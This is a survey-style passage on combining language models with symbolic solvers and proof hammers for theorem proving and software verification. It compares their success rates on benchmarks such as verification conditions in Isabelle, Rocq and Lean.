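LINC's gains may not carry over to current models, which reason much better than GPT-4 did in 2023. Even for small models, a solver is not always worthwhile. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) reports that direct answers were preferable for one version of Qwen and that a version of Phi had severe trouble writing the rules for the solver.

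Large problems can also be hard to write down correctly. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) tested GPT-4o on puzzles about who lives in which house, having it write a Python program to solve each one. It solved every puzzle with two houses and two features, but only 12.5% of those with six houses and six features. When it wrote the programs in the logic language Prolog, it solved none of the largest puzzles because the programs ran out of stack space.

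### Plans, lemmas and whole provers

A language model can also suggest the main idea of a proof, such as considering the smallest prime factor of n! + 1 in the earlier example, and leave the smaller goals to the prover. If the suggestion is useless or false, the prover fails to prove one of the smaller goals and the plan has to change.

*A Minimalist Proof Language for Neural Theorem Proving over Isabelle/HOL* (2025) introduces MiniLang, a language for such plans. The model writes the outline, and an improved version of Sledgehammer tries to prove each step. The model can also name lemmas to use or avoid, which Sledgehammer treats as hints, ignoring any that do not exist. Isabelle checks the finished proof, so it cannot contain an invented lemma.

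Adding a hammer can help a model that already writes good proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that a trained model with a tree search and a hammer proved 70.0% of a set of theorems about systems software. In a test without the hammer, trained models proved around 60%. The same models proved almost nothing without training, so training mattered more than the hammer.

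A language model can also contribute before a search begins. *Proof Strategy Extraction from LLMs for Enhancing Symbolic Provers* (2025) describes Strat2Rocq, which turns a language model's proof strategies into lemmas, proves them in Rocq and gives them to CoqHammer to use in its searches. The lemmas also helped an agent that combined a language model with CoqHammer, and they reduced the amount of text the model had to write.

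Language models can write provers as well. In *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (2026), a language model helped write a prover for Isabelle that calls a language model to suggest proof steps. *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes a coding agent that wrote an entire SMT solver, a prover for logic combined with theories such as arithmetic. On the one theory it covered, the solver handled nearly as many test problems as the established solvers Z3 and cvc5. The agent had the most trouble making the solver print proofs that Lean would accept, which needed a lot of human guidance and still failed on some problems.

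Apparently, no one has published an experiment in which a language model writes the clause-selection rule for a resolution prover. This would be much safer than having the model write a solver, because the choice of clauses cannot make a prover unsound. Rules that select clauses by age and weight are also very short, so a model could write many variants and test each one on TPTP.

### Both methods on the same problems

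*Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (Xu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared language models and hammers on 600 problems from software verification. A verification condition is a logical statement that must be true for a program to work as intended. For example, if a program reads item i of a list of length n, one condition is that i is always at least 0 and less than n.

Half of the problems come from small programs for tasks such as sorting, and the other half come from C code in real use, including parts of Linux and the Contiki operating system. About 2,400 hand-written rules translate the conditions into Lean, Isabelle and Rocq.

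The table gives the shares that each method proved in Isabelle.

| Method | One attempt | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer | 18.00% | – |
| MiniLang's model, with Sledgehammer | 2.08% | 11.46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.34% | 6.25% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74% | 3.42% |
| o4-mini (high) | 1.17% | – |

In Rocq, CoqHammer proved 5.67% of the problems, and the best language model proved 3.33% in eight attempts. The Lean test did not include a hammer, and the best model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, proved 3.00% in eight attempts.

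The hammers did best on the C code, proving 27.3% of the conditions, compared with 10.7% for the small programs. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers have tuned the underlying provers for industrial problems of this kind.

MiniLang's model did worse than Sledgehammer alone, even though it could call Sledgehammer. Its plans evidently kept it from solving problems that Sledgehammer could have solved directly. An easy remedy is to try the hammer on the whole goal before asking for a plan, as the agent in the Strat2Rocq experiment does.

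### Was the comparison fair?

The budgets are hard to compare. Each language model could write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt, and the proof checker had ten minutes for each proof. Sledgehammer made one attempt per problem, but it used eight outside provers, including E and Vampire. Several of the others are SMT solvers, so its score does not measure resolution alone.

The choice of problems favoured the language models. The researchers removed hints that human developers had added to help automated provers with the verification conditions. They then chose the problems so that five provers together would solve only 20–25% of them within ten minutes on a 12-core computer. Sledgehammer uses four of those provers or later versions of them, so its low score is largely a result of the selection. It would prove a much larger share of ordinary verification conditions. On the examples that come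 with one verification tool, the five provers still solved about 62% after the hints were removed.

But the test also put the models at a disadvantage, because they had to write each proof without seeing error messages. More than 24% of the proofs for Isabelle contained syntax errors, such as a missing bracket in a very long formula, and at least 9% failed because they used names that do not exist. A model that could read Isabelle's messages and try again would probably correct many of these mistakes. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison is a poor guide to what current models can do.

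*ProofCoder* (2026) describes an agent for Rocq that revises its proofs after failed attempts. The agent beat the best earlier results on difficult verification benchmarks, and the paper attributes much of the improvement to continuous reasoning and better proof repair.

Another comparison, *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026), favoured the larger language models. It examined 323 problems that a first automatic phase had left undecided. Simple symbolic methods for proposing candidate facts solved 75 of them without a language model. Llama-3.1-8B solved 229 on its own, and GPT-OSS-120B solved 314. Adding the symbolic candidates gave Llama a net gain of 36 problems but did not help GPT-OSS-120B, which had already found the same provable facts.
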